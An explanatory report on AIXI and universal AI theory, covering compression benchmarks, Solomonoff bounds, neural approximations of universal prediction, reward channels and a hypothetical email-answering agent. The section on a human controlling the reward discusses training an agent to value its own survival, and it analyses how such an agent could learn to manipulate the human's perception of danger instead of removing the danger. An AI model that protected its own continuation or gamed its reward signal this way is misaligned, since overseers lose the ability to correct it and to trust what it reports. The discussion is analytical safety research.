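The critics also claimed that researchers had promised from the beginning to scale up some crude general AI, and that "The scaling up has never happened." That no longer looks true, although researchers scaled up neural networks rather than context trees. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) credits the scaling of neural networks and their training data with the advances of the last 15 years.

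### Prediction as a measurable target

A third commenter thought AIXI does divide the problem usefully, because it reduces general intelligence to predicting sequences. General intelligence is hard to define, but anyone can measure how well a program predicts, and people tend to make progress on problems where they can measure success.

Predictors can be compared by how well they compress data. Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compression program that uses about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for a symbol to which the predictor gave probability $p$. Storing ten bits takes ten bits if the predictor gives every bit a probability of ½, but only about 4.7 if it gives 90% to the value it predicts each time and is wrong once. Language model training minimises this same quantity, so the better a model predicts text, the shorter the file it could compress the text into.

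Hutter turned the idea into a contest, the Hutter Prize, which rewards programs that losslessly compress one gigabyte of Wikipedia into the smallest file within set limits on computation. According to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), neural methods now lead both this contest and the similar Large Text Compression Benchmark. The top entry for the prize is a variant of CMIX, which combines many neural networks to predict one bit at a time.

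Good predictors of text also predict other kinds of data well. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only on text. Genewein and colleagues report that Chinchilla compressed small images to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 61.7% for the image format PNG, and recorded speech to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. The model's parameters didn't change during the test, so it must have picked up the patterns from the data it had just read.

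These figures leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while the test data took up one gigabyte. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for smaller networks that still compress better than standard programs when their own size is counted. They trained models on 165 gigabytes of text, images and audio. Networks with up to 20 million parameters, or about 40 megabytes, could beat standard compression programs on a gigabyte of data, but only on kinds of data they had trained on. Unlike Chinchilla, a small network trained on text and images did not compress audio well. Nobody knows at what size, between 20 million and several billion parameters, networks start to compress unfamiliar kinds of data well.

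The commenter was right that prediction is measurable and that progress on it would come. But the theory's measure would have pointed developers away from large language models. A contest that counts program size penalises a model for all the information it stores beyond the file being compressed, and much of a language model's usefulness comes from such information.

### Paying for the search in advance

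AIXI and most of the algorithms in this report search through hypotheses while they are working on a problem. A neural network can do much of this work beforehand. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to train networks to imitate Solomonoff's universal predictor:

1. Generate a random program in a simple language with seven instructions, and run it for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells. Keep up to 256 symbols of its output.
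2. Let the network read the output one symbol at a time and give a probability for each possible next symbol. It never sees the program.
3. Adjust the network's parameters so that it would have given the actual symbols a higher probability.
4. Repeat this 500,000 times, with 128 sequences each time.

After training, the parameters stay fixed. The network adapts to a new sequence only through what it has read of that sequence so far.

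The button example from the first section shows why this works. A generator that draws programs by coin flips produces the 3-bit program 32 times as often as the 8-bit one. If the agent keeps pressing left, both programs give rewards of 1 and 1, then the 3-bit program gives 1 and the 8-bit program gives 0. So among the training sequences that start with 1, 1, about 32 in 33 continue with a 1. The network gets the best score by giving this a probability of 97%, which is the 3-bit program's share in the table. It reaches the universal predictor's answer by matching frequencies, without a list of programs.

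Each prediction then takes a single pass through the network, but covering longer programs in training still takes exponentially more data. The training used 64 million sequences. If all seven instructions were equally likely, about one or two of the programs would start with any particular series of nine instructions. A particular series of 20 would come up only once in about a billion such training runs. For anything longer, the network has to generalise from programs it has seen to programs it hasn't.

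Grau-Moya and colleagues found that a generator that favours some combinations of instructions over others produces 137 times as many interesting programs as one that doesn't, a gain equivalent to about seven bits of program length. They also proved that the resulting predictor is still universal in the ideal case, as long as every program has some chance of appearing.

Grau-Moya and colleagues tested several kinds of network. When trained on data from random context trees instead of random programs, the largest Transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) predicted as well as context tree weighting, which is optimal for such data. The networks trained on random programs beat a benchmark calculated from the programs behind the test data, though the researchers describe this benchmark as loose. Larger networks did better. The training also slightly improved accuracy across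 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

The Transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols also failed on sequences of 1,024, whereas context tree weighting, an exact method, works at any length. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that training converges to the universal predictor if the network can represent it and the training procedure can find it, but they call these assumptions unrealistic and don't claim that their networks are universal.

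### Small average errors, large rare ones

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, bound the error of a network that approximates the universal predictor. They measure closeness by $\eta$, the average number of extra bits the network needs to encode a whole sequence. Solomonoff's bound limits the ideal predictor's total squared error in an environment of complexity $K$ to an amount proportional to $K$. The network's error can be larger by an amount on the order of $\eta \cdot 2^K$, and they prove that no better bound is possible.

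The proof uses rare openings. Suppose $\eta$ is only 0.01 bits, and the ideal predictor gives a certain opening a probability of $2^{-30}$. A network could replace its next 10.7 million predictions after this opening with coin flips and still be within 0.01 bits of the ideal on average, because the opening almost never occurs. But in an environment that always starts this way, the network would be useless for ten million symbols. AIXItl's running time has a factor of $2^l$, and a similar factor appears here in the possible error.

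The average error is much lower. If environments are weighted by their share of the training data, the extra squared error is at most $0.69\,\eta$, or less than 0.007 in this example. This helps explain how a model can do very well on benchmarks and still fail badly on an unusual task.

Li and Teng also show how to limit the extra error on an important type of task. If that type makes up a share $\lambda$ of the training data, the extra error averaged over its tasks grows with $\eta/\lambda$ instead of $\eta \cdot 2^K$. With a share of 1%, the factor is 100, even if each task would take thousands of bits to describe. Human writing provides this protection for language models, since people write mostly about what they care about. The improvement comes from choosing the data, much as a programmer can shorten AIXItl's search by choosing a language in which useful programs are short.

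### Hard problems and good-enough answers

Some critics on LessWrong argue that every computable approximation of Solomonoff's predictor amounts to brute force on a problem with no fast general method. *Complexity no Bar to AI* addresses a similar argument against powerful AI in general. It argues that hardness results usually concern exact solutions in the worst case. An intelligent agent can accept an approximate answer, use a method that is fast on typical inputs, specialise in the inputs it gets, or change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot doesn't need human eyesight if someone paints lines on the floor for it to follow.

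The essay's main example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. No known method solves every large instance quickly, but researchers have found the shortest route through a set of 85,900 cities, where the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. By 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible.

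This is a good answer to the claim that exponential worst cases make general intelligence impractical, but it gives less support to the claim that AIXI brings general intelligence closer. The shortcuts in the essay all give up exactness or generality, the properties that make AIXI and AIXItl universal. The essay also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that robots would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" humans have. A designer who aims for that has little use for an algorithm that covers every computable environment.

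One LessWrong user goes further and argues that intelligence consists of finding and exploiting abstractions, which an agent needs only because its resources are limited. AIXI has no such limits, so on this view it leaves out what one would want to understand. Someone who used to agree replied that the main missing piece had seemed to be a way to search simple hypotheses first, and that many ordinary training methods turn out to do this almost by accident. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite supporting research that found neural networks lean towards simple functions even before training.

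### How close language models come to AIXI

Genewein and colleagues argue that language models are among the most practical approximations of Solomonoff's predictor so far. The training is the same as in the experiment with random programs, except that people and their software produced the sequences. A model that predicted this data perfectly would assign weights to all the processes that might have generated a text and update them as the text continued, much as AIXI does with environment programs.

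| | AIXI | Agent built on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | Every computable environment | Patterns that the network can represent and has learned from its data |
| Weights | Halve with each extra bit of program length | Depend mainly on how common a pattern was in training |
| Choice of action | Searches all futures for the highest expected reward | Continues the text, usually after further training on feedback or rewards |
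| Guarantee | Predicts well in any computable environment | None for data unlike the training data |

Real models fall short of the ideal even as predictors. If a Bayesian predictor gives heads a probability of 70%, its average probability after one more toss must also be 70%, because the current probability already accounts for any change that could be predicted. Genewein and colleagues describe tests in which leading language models systematically broke this rule. They also point out that a Transformer processes only a limited amount of text at a time and isn't universal, and they write that the gap to Solomonoff's predictor is still large and will never close completely.

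Another problem with turning a predictor into an agent is that it can treat its own actions as evidence. Suppose a model has trained on the records of doctors who prescribe drug B to patients with an allergy and drug A to everyone else. Given a new patient and no information about allergies, it picks drug B by chance. If it then interprets its own choice as it would a doctor's, it will infer that the patient is allergic, although a random choice is no evidence of an allergy.

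In *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, Ortega (2026) proposes a universal agent that avoids this mistake. Its hypotheses are programs that generate whole histories, including the actions, and it updates their weights only when the world responds. In the example, the probability of an allergy would not change. The agent acts by picking a hypothesis at random according to the current weights and doing what that hypothesis would do next. Ortega proves that in the long run its actions match the behaviour it is supposed to continue, with only finitely many large deviations. The behaviours it can learn include maximising reward, following instructions and copying a demonstration. The agent is as incomputable as AIXI, but it resembles a language model more closely because it continues patterns instead of searching for the best plan.

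Search can still matter a great deal during training. In a chess experiment that Genewein and colleagues review, a Transformer learned from 10 million games whose positions the chess program Stockfish had rated by searching. The network then played strongly without looking ahead, on positions that were mostly new to it, though even with 270 million parameters it didn't quite match Stockfish. It benefited from the very large search that Stockfish had already done to produce the ratings.

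The tests of agents in the same review were less encouraging. In one benchmark, language models read up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) of expert play in six interactive tasks. They could explain how to play tic-tac-toe perfectly but often failed to play that way, and more examples frequently didn't help. Genewein and colleagues called such performance "brittle as of (early) 2026", but the tests they cite used models that are now well out of date. Newer systems do far more demanding work. For example, Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs in their October 2026 paper on how badly an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor can fail, and then checked and revised them.

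### Whether the theory guided the practice

There is little evidence that AIXI led anyone to these systems. In 2010 Veness and colleagues wrote that it had been unclear whether the theory could motivate practical algorithms, and they presented MC-AIXI-CTW as the first proof that it could. A few later projects also start from the theory. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) names the Hutter Prize as its original inspiration and uses a neural network to approximate the best possible compression program, to solve puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples.

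More often, the theory came after the practice. When Catt et al. introduced Self-AIXI, they pointed to the success of AlphaZero and its successor MuZero, which already combined learning with planning. Grau-Moya et al. and Genewein et al. use universal prediction to explain why language models work, but neither group says that it inspired the models' design.

Even the measurable target that the commenter credited to AIXI is older than AIXI. Claude Shannon treated English as a sequence of partly predictable letters in 1948, more than half a century before Hutter's first paper on AIXI. The critics in the thread were therefore largely right that writing down the slow algorithm would not produce the fast one. AIXI has mainly been useful here for explaining what successful predictors approximate and for proving, as Li and Teng did, how far an approximation can go wrong.

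## How much an agent can learn from observations and rewards

Even with unlimited computing power, an agent can learn only from its observations and rewards. Observations mostly show how the world works, while rewards show which outcomes to aim for.

*Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) illustrates the setup with a guessing game. In each cycle someone tosses two coins, and the agent guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads. The observation is the actual number of heads, and the reward is \$1 for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. After a few hundred tosses, the agent could learn from the observations alone whether the coins are fair, but not whether the game rewards correct or wrong guesses. A single reward would be enough to settle that. If the game paid for wrong guesses instead, the coins would fall the same way, but with fair coins the best guess would be zero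 or two heads instead of one.

Rewards also carry some information about the coins, so the division isn't strict. An agent that couldn't see the coins could still estimate their bias from how often each guess is rewarded. It would learn more slowly, because after wrongly guessing one head it couldn't tell whether there were zero heads or two. AIXI gives rewards a special role only when it plans. When it learns, it treats them like observations, because an environment program has to reproduce both.

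### How many errors an ideal predictor makes

Solomonoff's bound limits the total expected squared error of the universal prediction to $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$, where $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the true source $\mu$. The proof depends on one property of the universal prior, which Legg calls dominance. If $\xi(x)$ is the probability the universal prior gives to a sequence that starts with $x$, then

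$$\xi(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

because the prior is a weighted sum that includes $\mu$ itself with a weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$. The universal prior can therefore never fall behind the true source by more than a factor of $2^{K(\mu)}$, however long the sequence gets. Every prediction that is worse than the true source's uses up part of this allowance on average, so the total error is finite.

The argument is simplest when there is no randomness. Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints the sequence. The universal prior then gives every opening stretch of it a probability of at least $2^{-1000}$. Suppose also that the predictor always guesses the bit with the higher probability under this prior. Whenever it is wrong, the actual bit had a probability of at most ½, so the probability of the sequence so far falls by at least half. Since that probability can't fall below $2^{-1000}$, the predictor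 makes at most 1,000 errors, which over a billion bits is at most one in a million.

Noise slows learning, but it doesn't count towards $K(\mu)$, which measures only the rules of the source. Hutter also proved a bound for noisy sources. Suppose the rules take 1,000 bits to describe, and even someone who knew them would mispredict 10% of the bits. In the first million bits, the universal predictor would make at most about 18,000 errors beyond the 100,000 unavoidable ones. Over a billion bits, its error rate would be at most 0.05 percentage points above the minimum.

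These bounds don't determine when the errors occur. A short program can print a billion zeros and then switch to ones. The universal predictor will seem accurate for the first billion bits, then almost certainly be wrong at the switch.

A commenter on LessWrong raised another worry, that the constant in such guarantees could be enormous. A long-run guarantee is of little use if the first Graham's number of guesses are bad (Graham's number is far too large to write out in digits). The size of the constant depends on the reference machine. If the rules of the world take 1,000 bits to describe on that machine, the agent makes at most 1,000 errors in learning them, but a badly chosen machine can make the description far longer.

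### Cheap data and expensive search

About 1,000 bits of data, or 125 characters of text, can be enough for the ideal predictor to identify a 1,000-bit program. There are $2^{1000}$ candidates of that length. If the wrong ones match the data no better than coin flips, each new bit eliminates about half of those left. After 1,000 bits, about one wrong candidate remains on average, and after 1,020 bits the chance that any remain is about one in a million.

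Checking the candidates one by one takes a very different amount of computation. The table assumes a supercomputer that checks $10^{18}$ candidates per second, as if each check took a single operation.

| Length of the program | Data needed to single it out | Number of candidates | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | About 20 bits | 1 million | A trillionth of a second |
| 60 bits | About 60 bits | $10^{18}$ | About a second |
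| 100 bits | About 100 bits | $10^{30}$ | 40,000 years |
| 1,000 bits | About 1,000 bits | $10^{301}$ | $3 \times 10^{275}$ years |

Doubling the length of the program doubles the data needed but squares the number of candidates.

More data doesn't shorten this kind of search, because finding a program that is nearly right doesn't help locate a better one. Changing one bit of a program usually changes its behaviour completely. In contrast, a small change to a neural network's parameters changes its predictions only slightly, so training can improve them step by step. Practical learners of this sort use a lot of data to avoid a long search. MC-AIXI-CTW made a similar trade by restricting its hypotheses. Although Kuhn poker has short rules, MC-AIXI-CTW needed five million cycles to learn it.

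The figure of 1,000 bits also holds only if the data are informative. If a program began by outputting a billion zeros, its first 1,000 bits of output would be consistent with a vast number of other programs.

### When the agent has to act

Solomonoff's predictor receives the next bit whether or not it guessed correctly, but an agent observes only the result of the action it took. The agent can therefore learn to predict the consequences of its usual behaviour very accurately without learning anything about the consequences of other actions.

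Hutter gives an example in which each action is a 20-bit code and only one fixed code earns a reward, as with a combination lock. Describing the lock takes little more than the 20 bits of the code. A predictor that watched someone else enter the code repeatedly would make about 20 errors, plus a few more to learn that the code stays the same. An agent that has to find the code by trial and error may fail 1,048,575 times. For an environment with a $K$-bit description, the number of errors an acting agent makes, and so the data it needs, can therefore grow like $2^K$ instead of $K$. A faster computer wouldn't reduce the number of trials, because the agent can't work out the code by calculation.

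Some mistakes are also permanent, as in the earlier example of an environment that punishes one wrong first move forever. Legg doesn't count this as a flaw in AIXI, because an agent built to make the right move would fail if the consequences of the moves were swapped. But Orseau (2010) proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that AIXI is sometimes suboptimal in a certain sense, and that no other fixed prior removes the problem.

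An agent can learn more by exploring more. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) presents joint work with Cohen and others on Inq, an agent that is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. If Inq's horizon is bounded, its performance approaches the optimum in every computable environment. No deterministic agent can achieve this, but a randomized agent can, for example, explore with probability $1/t$ in cycle $t$, so that it explores less and less often without ever stopping for good.

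However, Catt and his colleagues also show that any agent with this kind of guarantee will eventually be incapacitated. It has to keep testing actions it knows little about, and some of them are traps. The guarantee still holds in a trap, because it requires only that the agent do as well as it can from its current position, where there may be nothing left to achieve. The researchers propose a safer agent, Mentee, which leaves exploration to a human mentor and asks for help less often as it learns. In small grid worlds with traps, Mentee did better than the agents that explored for themselves.

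Observations can also replace exploration. Hutter points out that an exponential error bound becomes harmless once the agent's history contains most of the information about its environment, because the exponent includes only the missing information. If the agent has read all but the last three bits of the lock's code, it will fail at most seven times.

### Feeding the agent the Internet Archive

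In a LessWrong discussion about the merits of the universal prior, one commenter proposed giving an AIXI-like agent everything people have already observed: "We could just dump in the Internet Archive raw". The commenter argued that the format wouldn't matter, because an agent that didn't know it would incur only a fixed penalty to learn it.

Another commenter replied that the agent would at first see such an archive only as a long string of characters. Telling the agent that the text is true wouldn't help, because it would still have to work out what the characters refer to among its own inputs. The commenter thought that this was nearly as hard as learning everything from scratch, and that people would have to do most of the intellectual work first.

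The ideal agent could learn an archive's file formats and writing systems by reading it. Reading an archive is a pure prediction problem, so Solomonoff's bound applies. If describing all the formats and writing systems took 100,000 bits, the agent would make at most about 100,000 extra errors while learning them, which is very few in an archive of trillions of characters.

The ideal agent can also connect the text to its other inputs. Suppose the archive contains the 20-bit code of the lock above, and that specifying that the lock uses the code in the text adds 8 bits to a hypothesis. Hypotheses in which the lock is unrelated to the text each need 20 bits to specify a code, and there are about a million of them.

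| Hypothesis | Share before trying the written code | Share if the lock opens |
|---|---|---|
| The lock uses the code in the text | 0.4% | 99.98% |
| The lock is unrelated, but has the same code by coincidence | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The lock is unrelated and has a different code | 99.6% | 0% |

The agent at first doubts that the text has anything to do with the lock. The written code is still about 4,000 times as likely to work as any other single code, so the agent tries it first. If the lock opens, the agent will trust the text almost completely, and a similar rule could then connect thousands of other passages to its inputs. As the critic says, the agent needs some experience outside the text for this, but it may not need much.

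The agent can't learn from the archive alone what it will be rewarded for. The archive contains a great deal about what people want, but the agent must receive some rewards before it can learn how they relate to what people want.

The first commenter also wondered how much data the agent would need to match what evolution has produced, which fits into a genome of at most a few gigabytes. A few gigabytes of sufficiently informative data could be enough for the ideal learner, and the archive is far larger.

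The critic is right about agents that search by enumeration. A penalty of 100,000 bits adds a constant to the number of errors, but it multiplies the number of candidate programs by $2^{100{,}000}$, or about $10^{30{,}000}$. In AIXItl, programs of 64 bits are too short to specify even one file format. MC-AIXI-CTW could read the archive, but a context of 96 bits would hold only twelve characters at a time.

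The critic went further and claimed, too broadly, that no computable version of AIXI would benefit from such an archive until people had put the knowledge into a usable form. Language models have since learned a great deal from text without anyone defining what the words refer to, though their developers select and clean it first.

### A human on the reward channel

AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself incomputable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. AIXItl can't simulate itself either. Critics conclude that such an agent would see no reason to protect the computer it runs on. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggests in *Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?* that rewards could teach AIXI to act on facts it can't represent.

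Armstrong suggests letting a human control the reward, lowering it whenever something dangerous approaches the machine and raising it when the agent protects or improves a robot that repairs the machine. The agent could then behave as if it valued its own survival. The human could also reward the agent for pressing a button that cuts its calculations short, which would help in the game where the opponent refuses to cooperate if the robot heats up. Armstrong claims only that this might work, and says it may require a human of "unfeasibly large intelligence".

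One commenter replied that training does nothing except change the prior. If $P$ is the agent's prior and $s_0$ is the training history, the agent starts its working life with

$$P'(s) = P(s_0 s \mid s_0)$$

which is the probability it gives to a continuation $s$ after it has seen $s_0$. A designer who knows which prior they want should therefore write it into the agent directly, the commenter argued.

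The formula is correct, but it describes all learning by AIXI, including everything it could learn from an archive. It counts against training only if the designer can write down the better prior, and judging examples is often easier than stating a general rule. The formula does show that training can only shift weight among hypotheses the agent already has, so it cannot produce the hypothesis "I am the computation in that machine". Training can at best favour a computable substitute, such as "my actions stop having effects when that machine breaks", which may be good enough for many purposes.

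Another commenter worried that AIXI would learn a related but wrong rule, such as "it is bad when the human senses danger". The agent might then remove the human's fear and leave the danger in place. I think this is the more serious objection, because the human can reward only what they notice, so the wrong rule predicts the rewards better than the right one.

Suppose the human misses one danger in a hundred, and the agent can tell from its observations when this happens. If a hypothesis says that the reward depends on actual danger, it can only account for the misses as noise, which lowers its log-likelihood by about 0.08 bits per danger. After 1,000 dangers, its likelihood is about $2^{81}$ times lower than that of the hypothesis that the reward depends on what the human notices. Unless this second hypothesis takes at least 81 more bits to describe, the agent will believe it, and more training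 of the same kind will only make the agent more certain. Better observations don't help either, because they show the agent exactly when the human is mistaken.

*The Problem with AIXI* makes a similar point about training an agent to improve itself. The agent would learn only which outputs make people reward it, and would not understand that the changes affect its own future actions.

### Rewards of a single bit

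A human who presses one of two buttons gives the agent at most one bit of reward per cycle. Catt, Veness and others examine what is lost when an agent receives only rewards of 0 or 1.

A simple way to convert other rewards to 0s and 1s is to make them random. Instead of a reward of 0.7, the environment gives a reward of 1 with probability 70% and otherwise 0, so the average stays the same. Catt proves that some such conversion preserves the expected total reward exactly if neither what happens next nor the agent's policy depends on past rewards. The standard models of reinforcement learning, in which everything depends on a current state that the agent may see fully or only in part, meet the condition on the environment.

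Without these conditions, an exact conversion can be impossible. In Catt's counterexample, the first reward is 0, ½ or 1 and the observation is always the same. After a first reward of 0, the agent earns 1 in every later cycle. After ½ it earns an average of 2/3 per cycle, and after 1 an average of 1/3. A single bit can't distinguish three first rewards, so two cases with different futures have to be treated as the same. This loses information the agent could use to predict later rewards. If the observation carried the same information, nothing would be lost, because the conversion leaves observations unchanged.

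Catt acknowledges that a policy ignoring past rewards can't learn from them, so the exact result doesn't cover learning agents. For learning agents, he proves that a universal mixture over environments with binary rewards keeps the dominance property that Solomonoff's bound relies on. An agent like AIXI can therefore still learn to predict its environment.

These results concern what is possible in the long run, but learning from binary rewards can be much slower. If one action always gives a reward of 0.5 and another always gives 0.6, an agent that receives the exact amounts needs to try each only once to tell which is better. With random binary rewards of the same averages, it would need about 200 tries of each before the difference reached two standard errors.

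Catt also considers sending each reward as a binary number, one bit per cycle. If the agent adds up the bits, it will prefer 011 to 100, although 100 is the larger number. The designer can correct this by giving each bit half the weight of the one before. The total reward is then correct if the agent's policy ignores the meaningless actions it takes while the number arrives.

The number of binary rewards an agent needs to identify its goal depends mainly on how much it already knows. Each reward can at best halve the number of equally likely goals. If observations have narrowed these down to about 1,000, ten well-chosen rewards could identify the right one. If the goal is an arbitrary rule that takes 10,000 bits to state and the observations reveal nothing about it, the agent needs at least about 10,000 rewards.

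### Rewards the agent doesn't perceive

Sometimes the agent doesn't observe the reward. For example, someone in Dominica who donates to a malaria charity to save a life in Africa usually doesn't see the result. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy studies such agents in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*.

In some problems of this kind, the agent can never find out which hypothesis is true, even if it can try every action forever without risk. Suppose that pressing the left button earns a reward under one hypothesis and pressing the right button earns it under the other, but the agent always observes the same thing. It could maximise its expected reward according to its current beliefs, but those beliefs would never improve.

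Kosoy therefore considers only rewards that depend on differences the agent could in principle detect. She proves that for every such reward there is an experiment that is certain to end and whose average result equals the reward the agent was getting when the experiment began. Conversely, any such experiment with a bounded result defines a reward.

The experiment may interfere with the agent's goal. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent uses levers to shape scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to see how it is doing, but opening it makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the paperclips. The agent has to look sometimes to learn, but it has to keep the shutter closed most of the time to make any paperclips. Similarly, an agent that has to ask a person how well it did can't ask all the time.

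Kosoy also bounds the agent's regret, which is how much less reward it earns than an agent that knew the environment from the start. The bound requires that the agent can see the full state of the world, that no mistake is irreversible, and that the experiment takes a limited time on average. In the long run, the bound's main term depends on how varied the possible reward rules are, but not on how varied the environment's possible laws are. Kosoy warns that the smaller terms might matter in practice.

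An agent can see everything except its reward, as in Kosoy's example of a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. The robot can see which metal each ball is made of, but doesn't know which metal is heavier. If the balls are all the same size, it can weigh one of each and then sort any number of balls without measuring its reward again.

The assumption that no mistake is irreversible rules out the agent's destruction, which would end its experiments. Kosoy suggests that an advisor who knows about the traps could steer the agent around them, and expects a similar result to be provable in that case.

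## Whether an email server would be enough

Suppose an agent's only connection to the world is an email server. Its observations are the emails that people and machines send it, and its actions are the emails it sends. Its reward is a number that comes from an operator who rates its messages, from the arrival of a reply, or from a measured outcome such as a sale.

The example is hypothetical, but it makes the question of the training signal concrete. The agent can learn to write useful mail only if four things are true:

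1. The incoming mail contains enough evidence about the world.
2. The agent can extract that evidence.
3. The agent's own mail has effects that it can discover.
4. The reward distinguishes good messages from bad ones.

The answers differ a great deal between AIXI, MC-AIXI-CTW and a language model that has already trained on other text.

### A year of mail

Suppose the server receives 200 messages a day, each 5,000 characters long, and the agent sends 200 a day and gets a reward of at most 8 bits for each one it sends.

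| | Per message | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Messages received | 1 | 73,000 |
| Characters | 5,000 | 365 million |
| Raw bits, at 8 per character | 40,000 | 2.9 billion |
| Bits after good compression, at about 1 per character | 5,000 | 365 million |
| Bits of reward, at most | 8 | 584,000 |

The raw total is the size of only 69 minutes of uncompressed mono sound at CD quality, but text contains many more facts than sound of the same size. The observations contain 5,000 times as many raw bits as the rewards, and about 600 times as many after compression.

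The figure for rewards is also too high. A rating carries 8 bits only if the operator uses 256 different scores equally often. A five-point scale gives at most 170,000 bits a year. If the operator just marks each message as good or bad, and 90% are good, the total falls to about 34,000 bits. At 30 seconds per message, the operator would still spend 100 minutes a day on ratings.

### A plan to run MC-AIXI on a university server

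In the discussion below *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, the commenter who had argued that general AI now lacks only efficiency made a similar proposal. They offered to run MC-AIXI on a university server, give it access to the whole machine, and publish logs of its misbehaviour. The observations would be the contents of a directory, and the actions would be Unix system calls (requests from a program to the operating system). The commenter would reward any behaviour that seemed interesting. They predicted that not much would happen, because they had no clear criterion for rewards and far too little computing power.

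Others in the thread mostly agreed. One expected the agent to damage itself long before it learned enough to be dangerous. Another thought it might overwrite some files, but noted that a modern computer is hard to break by acting at random. A critic gave a worse reason for doubt, wrongly claiming that MC-AIXI predicts its environment by trying random programs. It averages over its context trees exactly and uses random sampling only to plan.

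The server would give an agent much more practice than email would. An agent that took a tenth of a second per action could make 864,000 system calls a day and see each result immediately. But nobody could rate that many actions, and the agent would learn mainly about files. An email agent would get only 200 tries a day and might wait days for a reply, but the replies would come from people who know things about the world.

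Email is also harder to make safe. Commenters pointed out that one could run MC-AIXI inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one. But an email agent has to reach real people to do its job.

### What the agent could learn by reading

The commenter with the server plan also noted that an agent will never infer that an outside world exists if none of its inputs carry information about it. Email contains plenty of such information. Suppose twelve customers complain on the same morning that snow has delayed their parcels. If the complaints were independent, each with a probability of about 1 in 1,000, explaining all twelve would take about 120 bits. A hypothesis that includes a snowstorm might take 30 bits to describe the storm and one more for each complaint, or 42 bits in total. Even without having seen snow, AIXI would then consider the storm about $3 \times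 10^{23}$ times as likely as twelve coincidences.

AIXI can learn from false messages because it looks for the simplest explanation of why it received them. For a fraudulent invoice, that explanation includes a fraudster. The agent will miss facts that leave no trace in anyone's mail. If two possible worlds would produce the same mail and the same rewards whatever the agent did, it can't tell them apart, but it loses no reward by confusing them.

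So the first two conditions hold for AIXI, whose prediction errors stay within Solomonoff's bound. How much it learns in one year depends on the email the server receives, and it would learn very little if that were only password resets.

MC-AIXI-CTW fails the second condition. If it reads one character per cycle, each cycle takes 8 bits for the character, 8 for the reward and 5 for the agent's action. The longest context in the original experiments, 96 bits, would cover fewer than five characters. That is enough to learn some spelling, but not to connect a customer's question with the order number in the first line.

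A longer context wouldn't solve this. To use an order number from 1,000 characters ago, a context tree has to branch on everything in between, and the same 1,000 characters almost never occur twice. The tree would therefore treat nearly every message as a new situation.

A pretrained language model already has most of what it needs. A year of this mail comes to about 90 million tokens, while large models train on trillions, so the server would add little to the model's knowledge of English or of the world. It would mostly teach the model about one office, such as which supplier is always late.

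Email also shows how people deal with one another. Ortega argues in *Universal AI as Imitation* that people learn much of their intelligent behaviour from others, often without explicit reward. A child learns how to apologise and what counts as rude by picking up patterns in what others do and say. Email threads contain thousands of apologies, refusals and reminders, along with the replies.

### Learning to write

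An agent can read mail without first taking any correct action, but it has to send mail to learn what its own messages do. With 26 letters and a space, there are $27^{20}$, or about $4 \times 10^{28}$, possible messages of 20 characters. An agent that typed at random and sent 73,000 messages a year would take about $6 \times 10^{23}$ years on average to produce a particular one. Even if any of a billion different messages would work, the agent would take about 600 trillion years on average to produce one of them.

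Very short messages are easier. An agent restricted to three characters would type "yes" about once every 98 days. The number of possible texts grows quickly with length. A critic in the *Siren worlds* thread gave the example of a 1,000-letter essay, which has $27^{1000}$ possibilities, or about $10^{1431}$.

But a good learner would do better than type at random. The incoming mail contains many examples of messages that people understand, and the hypothesis that people also understand such messages when the agent sends them takes few bits to state. A predictor that needs about one bit per character gives a typical 20-character message a probability of about one in a million. An agent that sampled its messages from this predictor would produce readable text nearly every time.

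AIXI can find this shortcut because it considers every computable relation between what it sends and what comes back, but it might never use the shortcut. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* describes dogmatic priors, and a similar prior that favours sending nothing could make AIXI read mail forever without replying.

MC-AIXI-CTW can't find the shortcut, because it predicts its percepts but not its own actions. In the published experiments, it also plans at most 12 cycles ahead, too few to finish a 20-character message typed one character at a time. If each action were a whole message, its planner would have to consider every possible message at least once. The commenter who had written a version of the agent suggested using the sequence predictor to group actions into larger units, in effect giving the agent a vocabulary.

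People could instead make the task small enough for MC-AIXI-CTW. Suppose another program sorts incoming mail into 10 categories, and the agent only chooses among 16 standard replies. In a year, the agent could try each of the 160 combinations about 450 times, and it could probably learn which reply earns the highest rating in each category. But the other program would be interpreting the mail and people would have written the replies, which leaves the agent only the task of matching replies to categories.

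A language model can write sensible messages from the first day, so it can use its attempts to find out which sensible message works best. Even so, if one opening gets replies 10% of the time and another 12%, it takes about 3,900 messages of each kind to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. That is 39 days if the agent uses all its mail for the test.

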